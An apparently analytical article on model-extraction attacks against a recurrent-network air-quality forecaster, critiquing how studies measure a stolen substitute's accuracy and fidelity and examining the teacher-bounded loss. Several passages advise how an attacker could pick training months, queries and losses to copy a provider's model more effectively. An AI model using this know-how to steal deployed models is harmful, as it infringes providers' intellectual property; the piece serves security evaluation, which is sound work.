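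Chicco and colleagues are right that a change of units leaves R² unchanged, but R² still depends on how much the predicted quantity varies in the dataset. Suppose a temperature forecaster has a root-mean-square error of 2°C both over a whole year and over two weeks in July. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 8°C over the year, its R² is 1 − 4/64 = 0.94. If they have a standard deviation of 3°C over the two weeks, its R² is 1 − 4/9 = 0.56, although the forecasts are equally good. The claim by Chicco and colleagues that an R² of 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model, whatever the distribution of the data, is too strong.

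The same applies to fidelity, except that the spread that matters is in the original model's answers. If the original gives nearly the same answer to every test input, a tiny disagreement can make R² very low. If the original's answers are all identical, the denominator is zero and R² is undefined. By default, scikit-learn then returns 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for any other, even one that is off by a hundred-millionth.

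R² also depends on which mean the formula uses. *Molecular Modeling Studies of Thiophenyl C-Aryl Glucoside SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a drug-design study, scored test predictions against the mean of the training data. If the training mean in the five-hour example were 20 instead of 40, the denominator would rise from 1,000 to 3,000, and substitute A's accuracy would rise from 0.856 to 0.952 with the same predictions. This could matter for the air-quality data, because Takemura and colleagues trained on 2004 and tested on the first months of 2005. They describe the mean in their formula only as the average of the labelled data, which most naturally means the test labels.

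### Six outputs, one score

The air-quality forecaster returns six numbers, so reporting a single R² requires a way to combine six values. Scikit-learn can average them equally, weight each by its output's variance, or return them separately. Samuelson adds up the squared errors of all outputs and divides by the outputs' total spread, which is the same as weighting by variance.

The choice between an equal and a variance-weighted average can change R² substantially. Suppose four gas sensors each have a standard deviation of 200, temperature has one of 8 and humidity one of 0.4. A model has an R² of 0.9 on each of the four sensors and 0 on temperature and humidity, which it predicts no better than their means would. The equal average is 0.60, but the variance-weighted average is 0.90 because temperature and humidity account for less than 0.1% of the total variance.

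Takemura and colleagues do not state which average they used. The limits on disagreement hold for either one, as long as both models' scores use the same average. But we cannot tell from a combined score whether the substitute had learned to predict all six quantities or mainly the sensors with the largest readings.

### Why "87.2% accuracy" is misleading

Takemura and colleagues call R² accuracy and report the substitute's 0.872 as "87.2% accuracy". The same paper reports 97.5% accuracy for a substitute that recognises handwritten digits, but that figure is the share of digits the model gets right. An R² of 0.872 means that the substitute's squared error is 12.8% of the squared error from always predicting the mean. It does not mean that 87.2% of forecasts are correct, or that forecasts are within 12.8% of the measured value. The root-mean-square error is the square root of 0.128, or about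 36%, of a standard deviation. If nitrogen dioxide had a standard deviation of 30 micrograms per cubic metre, that error would be almost 11 micrograms per cubic metre.

R² percentages also make the substitute look closer to the original than it is. The substitute's squared error is 27% larger than the original's, even though its R² of 87.2% is 97% of the original's 89.9%. The substitute may still be good enough for a competing service, depending on what its customers need.

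### Why an hourly series needs a last-value baseline

R² compares a model's predictions with a baseline that always predicts the mean, but a more obvious forecast for the next hour's temperature is the current temperature. This last-value forecast, also called the naive or persistence forecast, requires no training and no queries.

The R² of a last-value forecast, which predicts that each reading will equal the one before it, depends on how strongly consecutive readings correlate. If this correlation is φ and the mean and variance of the series do not change over time, the forecast's mean squared error is 2(1 − φ) times the variance, so its R² is 2φ − 1. The forecast would match the substitute's R² of 0.872 at a correlation of 0.936 and the original's 0.8992 at a correlation of 0.95.

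Correlations that high are easy to reach with hourly data. For a sine wave with a period of 24 hours, φ is the cosine of 15 degrees, or 0.966. Repeating the last value then gives an R² of 0.93, higher than either model's score, even though the quantity goes through its full range every day.

*Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting* (2022) describes persistence as very reliable for weather series that vary little, but quickly ineffective for noisy, periodic or trending ones. For the same sine wave, the R² of this last-value forecast depends on the horizon, dropping to −1 at six hours ahead and −3 at twelve. At those horizons, the value from the same hour on the previous day would be a better baseline, and it would make no errors on a perfect daily cycle.

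In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise with a mean of zero, so no forecast can beat repeating the last value, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains. R² would not show this, because a random walk drifts so far from its mean that the last-value forecast typically scores about 0.99 over 1,000 steps. Any model that learned to repeat its latest input would score the same.

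Stock prices behave similarly. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) re-examined neural forecasts of the S&P 500 share index and found an average error of about 55 index points, statistically indistinguishable from the error of repeating the last value. Reporting only the best of several training runs, and scoring it against a smoothed version of the index, could lower this figure to about 34. Without a last-value baseline, readers could not have told that the model had learned almost nothing useful.

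Takemura and colleagues did not report a last-value baseline, so it is unclear how much forecasting skill the original model had for an attacker to copy. If the last-value forecast had scored an R² of 0.85 on their data, the original's squared error would have been 33% lower than that forecast's and the substitute's 15% lower, so the attacker would have captured less than half of the original's advantage. If the last-value forecast had scored 0.93, both models would have been less accurate than simply repeating the last value.

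The baseline is just as important for fidelity. Two forecasting models that both predict values close to the latest reading will make similar predictions, even if neither was trained on the other's outputs.

### What a study of regression extraction should report

A study should report R² against both the labels and the original model's answers, on the same test inputs, and state which mean and which average over outputs it used. It should also give the error for each output in its own units, such as degrees or micrograms per cubic metre, because a buyer or a regulator can judge those directly. Scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring* lists built-in functions for these scores, including R², root-mean-square error, mean absolute error and maximum error.

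The maximum error matters because an average can hide a rare but large disagreement. With a fidelity R² of 0.99 over 1,000 test hours, the substitute could match the original exactly in 999 hours and be off by more than three standard deviations in the other one. A study could also report averages by season or district. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) questions whether high-fidelity copies behave like the models they imitate, and cites earlier findings that equally accurate models can differ in how fairly they treat different groups.

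Even the worst error on a test set doesn't measure how accurate the copy is on inputs outside that set. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, notes that a copied decision tree can have high fidelity on ordinary data and still lack branches that no test input reached. It recommends that studies claiming to have recovered the original's function test on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) did this for copies of random forests and reported fidelity on uniform inputs and on test data separately. For a forecaster that takes 72-hour windows, uniformly random inputs would be jagged noise that no station could produce. Real records altered to include, for example, a heatwave in January or a sudden spike in one pollutant would be a more informative test.

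Fidelity also depends on how the attack was carried out. Samuelson, who allowed 500 queries, lists too few queries, an unsuitable type of substitute and badly chosen inputs among the possible reasons for a low score. A low fidelity R² is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, which shows whether fidelity was still rising when the attack stopped.

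Finally, a study needs a no-query baseline, which is a substitute of the same type trained for just as long on the same inputs, but with labels instead of the original's answers. The study should score this baseline and the last-value forecast against both the labels and the original's answers. The attacker's gain from the API is the difference in score between this baseline and the substitute trained with queries. Takemura and colleagues compared their attack with label training, but only for accuracy.

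## How close did a substitute come to an air-quality forecaster?

Takemura and colleagues trained an LSTM forecaster on ten months of air-quality readings. They gave an attacker three months of that data and access to the forecaster's predictions, and trained a plain recurrent network as the substitute. On readings from the following year, the original had an R² of 0.8992 and the best substitute had 0.872. The scores are close, but much of the substitute's accuracy may have come from labels the attacker already held.

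A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary of it, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In a plain recurrent network, the hidden state after hour t is

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_{t−1} + b)

where x_t contains that hour's readings, the weights W, U and b are the same for every hour, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. After the 72nd hour, a final layer turns the hidden state into six forecasts. The influence of early readings tends to fade along the way. If each step reduced it by 10%, a reading from 24 hours earlier would keep 8% of its influence, and one from 71 hours earlier 0.06%.

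An LSTM adds a memory cell to a plain recurrent network, along with learned gates that control what the cell keeps. A standard LSTM layer therefore has four times as many parameters as a plain recurrent layer of the same size, so an attacker needs less computation to train a plain network. The plain network's short memory may not have reduced its accuracy much here, because the next hour's air quality depends mostly on the last few hours.

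### Ten months for the original, three or six for the attacker

The readings come from the Air Quality dataset in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) public repository. The dataset covers 13 quantities hourly from 10 March 2004 to 4 April 2005. Takemura and colleagues kept six of them, including the responses of four gas sensors, which were for carbon monoxide, non-methane hydrocarbons, nitrogen oxides and nitrogen dioxide. A customer who wanted concentrations in micrograms per cubic metre would have had to convert the forecasts of these sensor responses.

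The original model trained on the 2004 readings, and both models were tested on the 2005 readings. If the record has no gaps, this gives about 7,000 training windows and 2,200 test windows. An attacker with three months of data holds 30% of the training windows. The test windows all fall between January and early April.

The substitute first trained for 10,000 steps on the labels alone, which required no queries. It then trained for another 10,000 steps with the new loss, which compares the substitute's error on each label with the original model's. Each step is one update from a batch of sixteen windows, so each stage went through three months of data about 75 times, or six months about 37 times.

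### The result depended on the months

The attack did not work with every three-month sample. When the attacker had data from July to September, training on the labels failed, and the second stage did not fix the substitute.

The seasons may be part of the reason. A substitute trained only on July to September has to forecast winter from summer data, while the original also trained on March and on October to December. The April to June data at least begins with weather like that at the end of the test period. Because the dataset contains only one summer, checking this explanation would have required keeping some summer weeks out of the original's training data and testing on those as well.

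If seasonal differences cause the problem, an attacker could easily miss it. Test windows held back from the July to September data would come from the same season as the training windows, so a substitute could do well on them and still fail in January. An attacker who wants a copy that works all year would do better to train it on three separate months, such as April, August and December, than on three consecutive ones.

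Takemura and colleagues also tried an LSTM as the substitute. Their abstract lists a more complex architecture among the things that make extraction efficient, but the LSTM did worse with data from April to June. Even with a more powerful substitute, the attack's success therefore still depended on which months of data the attacker had.

Many of these results appear only in graphs, so it is hard to calculate how much the second stage added for each set of months, and 0.872 looks more typical than it was. An attacker with data from one arbitrary quarter of the year could get anything from that score to outright failure.

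In the journal version, *Model Extraction Attacks on Recurrent Neural Networks*, published later the same year, Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2020) make the same general claims for the new loss and for a more complex substitute. The scores of 0.8992 and 0.872 come from the February preprint.

### An earlier test of direct imitation

The preprint reports no substitute trained by direct imitation, but the same researchers had tried one a year earlier. Takemura, Yanai and Fujiwara (2019), in *Accuracy evaluation of Model Extraction Attacks against Recurrent Neural Networks*, a Japanese conference paper, used the same six quantities and the same 72-hour windows. They gave the attacker one, three or six months of data and compared four ways of training a plain recurrent network:

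- on the labels, with absolute error and no queries
- on the original's answers, with squared error (direct imitation)
- with a teacher-bounded loss that squares the error on the label
- with a teacher-bounded loss that does not square it

Direct imitation did worse than label training, and both teacher-bounded losses did better. With the unsquared version, the substitute reached 85.9% with one month of data, 87.8% with three and 88.3% with six, while the original model reached 94.5%. The paper calls these percentages "accuracy" without defining accuracy for regression, so we cannot compare them with the R² values from 2020. Each percentage is also an average over two sets of months. The three-month figure combines April to June with July to September, so it hides the difference between those periods that mattered in 2020.

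The poor result for direct imitation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison with label training changed both the substitute's targets and its loss, from absolute to squared error. On sensor readings in the hundreds, squaring alone could disrupt training. Takemura and colleagues thought the large squared loss had kept the substitute from converging, meaning that its training stopped before its predictions had settled. A run with absolute error on the original's answers would have shown whether the targets or the loss caused the poor result.

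They also suspected that other runs had not converged, since substitutes trained on equal amounts of data from different months differed in accuracy. They predicted that with enough data and training, every loss would lead to the same accuracy. If this prediction is right, the original's answers save the attacker some computing time but do not lead to a better model.

The 2020 experiment did not settle the question, because its training was not clearly longer. The 2019 paper lists 45 epochs (passes through the data) for each month of data the attacker holds. Taken at face value, that means about 1,800 updates with one month of data, 18,000 with three and 73,000 with six. The 2020 experiment used 20,000 steps, which is slightly more than the 2019 figure for three months and far fewer than the figure for six. The 2019 settings also make it impossible to tell whether more months helped because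 of the extra data or the extra updates, since the substitute with six months had six times as much data and about 40 times as many updates as the substitute with one.

### Why the digit classifier was easier to copy

The 2019 paper also includes an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier, in which the substitute classified 97.5% of digits correctly, compared with 97.3% for the original. Two differences help explain why the forecaster was harder to copy.

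The first is that the digit classifier gave more answers per query. It read each image as a sequence of 28 rows and returned class scores after every row. The attacker could choose which row's scores to use. Those after row 27 turned out to be the most useful, but even those after row 21 were enough for a substitute with 95% accuracy. A forecaster that returned a prediction after every hour would not help in the same way. Its prediction after hour 40 estimates the readings in hour 41, which the attacker has already submitted as part of the window, so only the prediction after the 72nd hour provides new information.

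The other difference is in the attacker's data. For the digits, the researchers divided 55,000 training images into five equal parts, trained the original on four and gave the fifth to the attacker. The original was not trained on the attacker's images, so its outputs for them reflected what it had learned from the other 44,000. In the air-quality experiment, the attacker's months were part of the original's training data. A model usually fits its training data more closely than new data, so its predictions for those windows tend to be close to the labels, which the attacker already has. Windows from any month outside the attacker's labelled data might have been more informative queries, even without a measured 73rd hour.

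The digit experiment is also better evidence than the air-quality one for using an LSTM as the substitute. A plain recurrent network needed 1,375 images to reach 90.3% accuracy, while an LSTM needed about 500.

### How much did the queries add?

An attacker with three months of data can get an R² of 0.872, while the original model used ten months. Needing less data saves money if readings are expensive to collect, but the attack is responsible for that saving only if training on three months of labels alone would not have been enough. Hourly air quality may be easy to learn, in which case the original did not need all ten months either.

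A no-query baseline could settle this if it trained for as long as the attack, but Takemura and colleagues do not say whether theirs stopped after the first 10,000 steps or continued for another 10,000. A set of runs like this would separate the possible causes:

| Training of the three-month substitute | Steps | What the run would show |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 10,000 | The starting point for the attack |
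| Labels only | 20,000 | The gain from longer training |
| Labels, then the new loss | 10,000 + 10,000 | The gain from queries, compared with the second row |
| Labels, then direct imitation | 10,000 + 10,000 | Whether the answers are better targets than the labels |
| Original's answers only | 20,000 | The value of queries to an attacker without labels |

The third row is the published attack, and the published baseline is the first or second row. If label training reached 0.850 after 10,000 steps and 0.868 after 20,000, the gain attributed to the queries would be 0.022 compared with the shorter run and 0.004 compared with the longer one.

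This is a serious gap because the second stage still trains the substitute on labels, so the substitute would probably improve somewhat during those 10,000 steps even if the original's answers were worthless.

The last row of the table matters most for a provider whose customers have no labels of their own. The queries might greatly help an attacker who has no measurements, even if they add almost nothing for one who has three months of them.

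The test data also come from a single record and a single three-month period. Neighbouring windows share 71 of their 72 hours, so the 2,200 windows contain far less independent evidence than 2,200 non-overlapping ones would. A few unusual weeks in the winter of 2005 could have changed the gap between 0.872 and 0.8992. Repeating the attack with several stations and several years would show how much the gap varies.

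Besides accuracy and fidelity, Oliynyk and colleagues list transferability as a common measure of a stolen model. It is the extent to which inputs designed to mislead the substitute also mislead the original. Takemura and colleagues did not measure this either, so their experiment provides very little evidence about how well a substitute would help an attacker manipulate the official forecaster.

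### Later extractions of forecasting models

Little of the later work deals with forecasters. In their 2025 survey, Zhao and colleagues give separate treatment to attacks on text, vision and graph models but not to attacks on forecasting.

The most relevant advance concerns recurrent networks in general. In *Beyond Feedforward Networks*, Wei, Lei and colleagues (2026) recover the parameters of recurrent networks built from ReLU units, and believe they are the first to do so. Earlier attacks of this kind targeted feedforward networks, where each layer has its own weights and passes its output only to the next layer. A recurrent network that processes 72 hours of data can be written as a feedforward network with 72 layers that all share the same weights. Attacking it layer by layer would fail if small errors grew with each layer.

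Wei and colleagues avoid this by choosing inputs that make the recurrent network behave like a much shallower feedforward one. The feedforward network's depth depends on the number of recurrent layers in the original, not on the sequence length. They extract the feedforward network's weights and translate them back into weights for the recurrent network.

The translation takes extra work because, as in ordinary ReLU networks, the attacker cannot determine the scale of each unit's weights from the model's answers. In a recurrent network, the same unit appears in both the previous hour's hidden state and the current one. The attacker may recover it at twice its true scale in one place and at its true scale in the other, or recover the units in a different order in each place. The attacker must then match both the order and the scale before combining the pieces.

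Wei and colleagues extracted five architectures with up to three recurrent layers, both from raw numerical outputs and when the attacker saw only the predicted class. In another test with raw outputs, they extended the sequence from 20 steps to 1,024 without changing the original model's parameters, so a 72-hour window would not by itself be too long. The attack would still not apply to the air-quality forecaster, because its LSTM has no ReLU units, but a provider with a ReLU-based recurrent forecaster has more reason to worry.

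A report from AIShield (2024), a security vendor, describes a black-box extraction of an air-quality forecaster that used 50,000 queries and produced a substitute with a relative root-mean-square error of 0.05. This is weak evidence, because the report rates the threat as critical and recommends the vendor's own defence product, and because the error could be relative to the mean, the range or the standard deviation of the series, which are very different standards. The number of queries is still informative, because collecting 50,000 different hourly windows from one station would take nearly six years. An attacker making that many queries would therefore need many stations or invented inputs.

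Other recent tests cover regression models that do not forecast a time series. Samuelson's extraction tests included models that predict house prices and the release years of songs. But the models he attacked already had one of two privacy protections, so his results are better evidence about those protections than about how easily an ordinary regression model can be copied.

*Distilling Time Series Foundation Models for Efficient Forecasting* (2026) describes a problem with compressing large pretrained time-series models. When a model forecasts many steps ahead and each step counts equally in training, the easier short-term forecasts dominate what the student model learns. A thief who copied a week-long air-quality forecast this way could end up with a substitute that matches the original closely for the first few hours and poorly by the end of the week. The experiment by Takemura and colleagues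 could not reveal this problem because their forecaster predicted only the next hour.

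## Why does the loss stop helping when training on labels has failed?

The loss in the second stage of the attack measures the substitute's error against the labels and uses the original's answers only to weight that error. A substitute that has learned little from the labels is usually further from them than the original is, so its errors count in full almost every time and the second stage amounts to more training on the labels. This explains the failure with the July to September data if the substitute fitted those months badly. If it fitted them well and failed only on the winter test, the loss may have worked as intended without helping, because the attacker had no winter windows to apply it to.

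### A loss from object detection

The 2019 paper by Takemura and colleagues credits the loss formula used in the attack on forecasters to Chen, Choi and colleagues, who wanted to make object detectors faster (*Learning Efficient Object Detection Models with Knowledge Distillation*, 2017). The abstract of the journal version nevertheless presents the attack as the result of Takemura and colleagues "newly configuring a loss function".

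A detector of the type they used proposes boxes in an image, classifies what is in each box, and outputs numbers that shift and resize the box to fit the object. Those numbers are a regression output. Large networks do all this accurately but slowly, so Chen and colleagues trained small ones with a large one as the teacher. They saw two dangers in having the student copy the teacher's numbers. A bad answer can be off by any amount, and it can pull the student away from the true box. They therefore used the teacher's error as a bound:

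L_b = ‖R_s − y‖² if ‖R_s − y‖² + m > ‖R_t − y‖², and 0 otherwise

L = smooth L1(R_s, y) + v · L_b

Here ‖R_s − y‖² is the student's squared error, summed over all outputs, v is a weight and m is a margin. The teacher-bounded loss always includes the smooth L1 loss, and it adds the squared penalty until the student's squared error is at least m below the teacher's. Takemura and colleagues used the same formula in 2020, with air-quality readings instead of boxes.

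Chen and colleagues tested the bound on two public image collections, PASCAL and KITTI. Their student had 11 million parameters and their teacher 138 million. The scores are mean average precision, a standard measure of detection quality with a maximum of 100:

| Detector | PASCAL | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Student, no teacher | 54.7 | 49.3 |
| Student, copying the teacher's boxes with squared error | 54.6 | 48.5 |
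| Student, teacher-bounded loss | 55.9 | 50.1 |
| Teacher | 70.4 | 59.2 |

Copying the teacher's boxes made the student slightly worse, while the bounded loss closed about 8% of the gap to the teacher on both datasets. Chen and colleagues consider a gain of one point very significant in object detection. Their other techniques achieved more. On PASCAL, training on the teacher's class probabilities, with extra weight on the background class, added 3.0 points, and matching the teacher's hidden layers added 3.3.

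Even the small gain from the bounded loss may not have come from the teacher. The bounded loss adds a squared error on the labels to the usual smooth L1 loss, and the teacher was so much better than the student that this term probably applied to most boxes. The published comparison does not include a student trained with the squared term always on and no teacher, which would have shown how much the bound itself contributed.

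Some object detection work does copy the teacher's boxes. *Distilling Object Detectors with Task Adaptive Regularization* (2020) uses them as extra regression targets alongside the labels, but warns that the parameters that best imitate the teacher may not be the best for detection.

### What the original's answer can change

Suppose the label is 10 and the substitute predicts 4, with m = 0 and v = 0.5, the weight that Chen and colleagues used. The smooth L1 loss is 5.5 and the squared error is 36, so the total loss is 5.5 + 0.5 × 36 = 23.5. The smooth L1 term contributes −1 to the gradient and the squared term contributes 0.5 × 2 × (4 − 10) = −6, for a total of −7. Because the gradient is negative, training raises the prediction.

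Neither calculation uses the original's answer. That answer only determines whether the squared term applies, which it does whenever the original is closer to the label than the substitute is. Here, that means any answer strictly between 4 and 16.

| Original's answer R_t | Teacher-bounded loss (gradient) | Direct imitation, squared error (gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 (−1) | 4 (4) |
| 9 | 23.5 (−7) | 25 (−10) |
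| 11 | 23.5 (−7) | 49 (−14) |
| 15 | 23.5 (−7) | 121 (−22) |
| 17 | 5.5 (−1) | 169 (−26) |

Direct imitation gives a different gradient for every answer, and an answer of 2 pulls the substitute away from the label. The teacher-bounded loss has only two possible gradients, both of which move the substitute towards the label, so the attacker uses each numerical answer only to choose between them.

The switch also ignores the direction of the original's error. If the label is 10, answers of 9 and 11 are both off by 1, so they have the same effect on training whatever the substitute predicts. An attacker who uses this loss therefore cannot learn from the answers whether the original tends to forecast too high or too low. The loss is also lowest when the substitute predicts the label exactly, even if the original's answer is far from the label, so it is a poor choice for an attacker who wants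 fidelity.

The formula adds up the squared errors of the forecaster's six outputs before making the comparison, so all six share one switch per window. If the gas sensors have the largest errors, those errors also determine the weight on the temperature forecast.

The bound can still be useful when a label is wrong. Suppose a sensor fault produces a reading of 100 in an hour when the true level was about 20, and the original predicts 22. A substitute that predicts 20 is further from the faulty label than the original, so the penalty applies and the gradient is −81. Once the substitute's prediction passes 22, the penalty switches off and the gradient shrinks to −1. If the penalty always applied, the gradient would still be −71 at a prediction of 30, and training would keep pushing the prediction strongly towards the faulty reading. *Synthetic data generation method for data-free knowledge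 distillation in regression neural networks* (Zhou and Chiam, 2023) also describes the teacher's predictions in this loss as an upper bound rather than a target. But the bound can limit such overfitting only after the substitute has become about as accurate as the original.

### What happens to a poor substitute

Takemura and colleagues attribute the July to September failure to underfitting, meaning the substitute had not learned even its own training data well. In their view, comparing an underfitted substitute's error with the original's provides little information. The formula supports this view and also shows what the second stage does instead.

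The original's R² of 0.8992 corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.10, with the variance of the labels as the unit. A substitute that has learned nothing beyond the mean has a mean squared error of 1. If both models' errors follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and are unrelated to each other, we can calculate how often the substitute will happen to be closer to the label, which switches the penalty off at m = 0:

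| Substitute's R² | Penalty off, one output | Penalty off, six outputs with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.872 | 46% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 4% |
| 0 | 20% | 0.7% |

When six errors are added up, the copy is much less likely to beat the original by luck. The six readings respond to the same traffic and weather, so their errors are probably related, and the true shares would lie between the two columns. The penalty probably applied even more often in the actual attack, because the original had already trained on the attacker's windows.

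For a substitute with an R² of 0, the penalty therefore applies to between 80% and 99% of the windows. In most of the remaining windows, the substitute's prediction happened to be close to the label, and such small errors produce little gradient with or without the penalty.

With the penalty on, the loss is smooth L1 plus half the squared error, both measured against the label. For errors below 1, this is ½e² + ½e² = e², which is twice the smooth L1 loss. Doubling a loss does not move its minimum. It also barely changes the path of training with Adam, the optimiser in the 2019 experiments, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. For errors above 1, the squared term gives large errors more weight than smooth L1 does. That could help or hurt, but the attacker can calculate the squared term from the labels alone.

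An attacker whose training on the labels has failed therefore gets the least help from the original model, despite needing it most. If that training has worked, the switch changes often enough to have some effect, but the substitute has less room to improve.

Chen and colleagues found a similar limit in object detection, where underfitting is common. Training on the teacher's outputs raised their student's PASCAL score from 54.7 to 58.4 on test images, but lowered it from 79.6 to 78.3 on training images. This suggests that the outputs helped the student generalise without helping it fit its training data. Most of the test improvement came from the class probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence about the regression bound. Matching the teacher's hidden layers, which an API does not return, raised the training score to 80.9, or to 83.5 when combined with the outputs.

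### The margin

The margin m makes the penalty harder to switch off. Suppose the label is 10 and the original answers 7, for a squared error of 9:

| Margin m | Predictions that switch the penalty off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 to 13 |
| 5 | 8 to 12 |
| 8 | 9 to 11 |
| 9 or more | none, except that at m = 9 a prediction of exactly 10 has no error to penalise |

Once m exceeds the original's squared error on a window, even a perfect substitute can't switch off the penalty for that window. Once m exceeds the original's largest squared error on any of the attacker's windows, the penalty is always on. The second stage then minimises

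smooth L1(R_s, y) + v · ‖R_s − y‖²

which contains no answers at all. The attacker could run it offline without having made a single query.

Takemura and colleagues report that the margin m stops making a difference above about 5, and that above 10 the penalty is on almost all the time. This would be expected if they had rescaled each reading to a standard deviation of 1. The original model's squared error, summed over six outputs, would then average about 0.6 given its test score. If the errors were normally distributed, this sum would exceed 5 on at most about 0.4% of windows, even if all six errors always rose and fell together. Without rescaling, the result would be hard to explain, because a sensor with a standard deviation of 200 and an R² of 0.9 has a mean squared error of 4,000, so a margin of 5 or 10 would almost never affect whether the penalty was on.

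If the experiment followed the printed formula, any gain over label training at these margins must therefore have come from something other than the answers. Possible sources are the second stage's 10,000 extra training steps, the greater weight it gave to large errors, and small random differences between runs. The switch could still turn off a large gradient on the few windows where the original model's error was very large. But if those windows had mattered much, the choice between a margin of 5 and one of 10 should have mattered too.

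It is less certain that the experiment followed the formula, because the 2020 paper's description of the second stage is ambiguous. The original model's answers may have replaced the labels everywhere in the loss. The term ‖R_t − y‖² would then be zero, so the penalty would apply at every margin and m would have no effect. That conflicts with the report that m mattered below about 5, unless those differences were due to chance.

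Alternatively, the answers may have replaced the labels only in the smooth L1 term. With a label of 10 and an answer of 9, the loss would then be lowest at 9.5. The answers would be real targets, the margin would still affect the squared penalty, and a gain at large margins could come from the queries. The experiment's code, or a rerun of both versions, would settle this, but the most natural reading is still that the formula is correct as printed.

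The 2019 experiments provide the best evidence that the bound helped. The losses that Takemura and colleagues tested that year had no smooth L1 term, so a window with the penalty off had no influence on training. In the version without squaring, the loss with the penalty on is the length of the error vector. For a single output, this is the absolute error, which was also the loss in their label training. The bounded version therefore differed from label training mainly in switching the penalty on and off and in how it combined the six outputs, and it did better.

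The same paper reports that accuracy fell when the margin rose from 5 to 100, and suggests that overfitting may have occurred at 500. A larger margin keeps the penalty on for longer, so both observations are consistent with the idea that switching it off had kept the substitute from fitting the labels too closely. They are hard to reconcile with the 2020 finding that margins above 5 are interchangeable, unless the two experiments scaled the data differently. They could also be due to chance, or to the incomplete training that Takemura and colleagues suspected.

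### Three causes of failed label training

Zhou and Chiam write that how well a student imitates its teacher depends on the student's capacity, the data and the optimisation process. Label training can fail because of any of the three, and we cannot tell which from a low R² on the 2005 test. A different loss reliably fixes only one of them.

Training on labels can fail because of poor optimisation, where the network could represent a good forecaster but training has not found the right parameters. The learning rate may be too high or too low, the training too short, or the starting values unlucky. A different loss, such as one less sensitive to outliers, can fix this because it changes the gradients. Direct imitation might also help if the original's answers vary more smoothly than the measurements, since smooth targets are easier to learn. The teacher-bounded loss helps less, because with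 a poor substitute its gradients are nearly the same as those of a loss on the labels. An attacker would do better to try longer training, another learning rate and several random starts first, since none of these requires queries.

**Too small a model.** No setting of the network's parameters gives good forecasts. A different loss can then only change which errors the network makes. Replacing noisy labels with better targets does not help much either. For squared error, if f(x) is the average label for input x,

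average of (R_s(x) − y)² = (R_s(x) − f(x))² + variance of y around f(x)

The last term does not depend on the substitute, so with unlimited data, the small network that best fits noisy labels also best fits a perfect original that always answered f(x). With limited data, cleaner targets can bring the attacker closer to that network, but they can't produce a better one.

Training on labels can fail because the data do not cover the test conditions, even when the network fits its training months well. If July to September had an average temperature of 25°C and a standard deviation of 6°C, a winter reading of 5°C would be 3.3 standard deviations below the average. Many networks could fit the summer data equally well and still give different forecasts from such a reading. No loss on summer windows can reliably show which forecast is best, because none of those windows includes winter conditions.

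The answers could help here only if the attacker submits winter windows. The teacher-bounded loss needs a label for every window, so the attacker could use it only on winter windows whose 73rd hour was measured. Direct imitation would also work on winter windows without that measurement.

If the substitute's winter forecasts rise and fall with the readings but are consistently too high, a few winter labels or answers would be enough to correct them.

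Too small a model is the least likely cause of the July to September failure, because the same type of plain recurrent network reached an R² of 0.872 on the same test after training on other months. Missing winter data is a plausible cause, for the seasonal reasons above. But it can't explain everything, because the LSTM substitute did worse with the April to June data, which are closer to the test season. That result suggests a problem with optimisation or overfitting, which is a greater risk for larger networks, rather than a lack of capacity.

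### How to tell the causes apart

The attacker can start by comparing errors on three sets of windows: those used in training, others from the same summer, and the winter test. The summer windows should come from whole weeks that the attacker left out of training, with a gap of at least 72 hours on either side. Otherwise they would share most of their readings with the training windows, and the error on them would look too low.

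| Cause | Training error | Error on other summer windows | Winter error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | High | High | High | Longer training, another learning rate or new starting values |
| Too small a model | High | High | High | A larger network, but not longer training |
| Missing winter data | Low | Low | High | Winter windows in training |

Overfitting, by contrast, would produce a low training error and a high error on the other summer windows. The first two causes in the table produce the same errors, so the attacker has to change one thing at a time to distinguish them. For example, the attacker can train the plain network on the labels of all ten months that the original had. If it then forecasts the winter well, it is large enough.

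Replacing some of the summer windows with the same number from November and December, while keeping the number of training steps unchanged, would show whether coverage was the problem. Adding the winter windows without removing any summer ones would also give the network more data, so an improvement could come from either the wider coverage or the extra data.

A much easier check is to record how often the penalty is on during the second stage, since the attacker already has the substitute's prediction, the original's prediction and the label for every window. If the penalty was on for nearly every July to September window at a small margin, the substitute was much worse than the original even on its own training data, as Takemura and colleagues suggest. If it was often off, the substitute fitted the summer data about as well as the original did, and underfitting cannot explain the failure.

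Running the second stage in three versions, each from the same first-stage substitute and for the same 10,000 steps, would show whether the answers contributed anything. The first version uses the real answers. The second keeps the penalty on throughout, so it needs no queries, and it is a fairer baseline than smooth L1 alone because it includes the squared term. The third shuffles the original model's errors among the windows, so the penalty still switches off, but no longer specifically on the windows that the original predicted poorly.

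If the real answers beat both the shuffled errors and the permanent penalty over repeated runs, the queries contributed to the result. If the shuffled errors do as well as the real answers and both beat the permanent penalty, the benefit comes from reducing the penalty occasionally, which an attacker can do without an API. If all three versions score the same, the second stage was effectively more training on labels.

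## Which losses and queries let a substitute learn from the original model's answers?

Direct imitation uses the full value of every answer. Whether the substitute is accurate depends as much on which inputs the attacker submits as on how good the answers are compared with any labels the attacker has.

The choice between squared, absolute and Huber loss matters less when a substitute trains on the original model's answers than when it trains on labels. Suppose the pollution level after a certain set of readings is 20 four times out of five and 70 the fifth time, because of a nearby bonfire. A model trained on these labels learns to predict the mean, 30, with squared loss and the median, 20, with absolute loss. An accurate original trained with squared loss answers 30 every time, so a substitute flexible enough to reproduce that answer learns 30 under all three losses.

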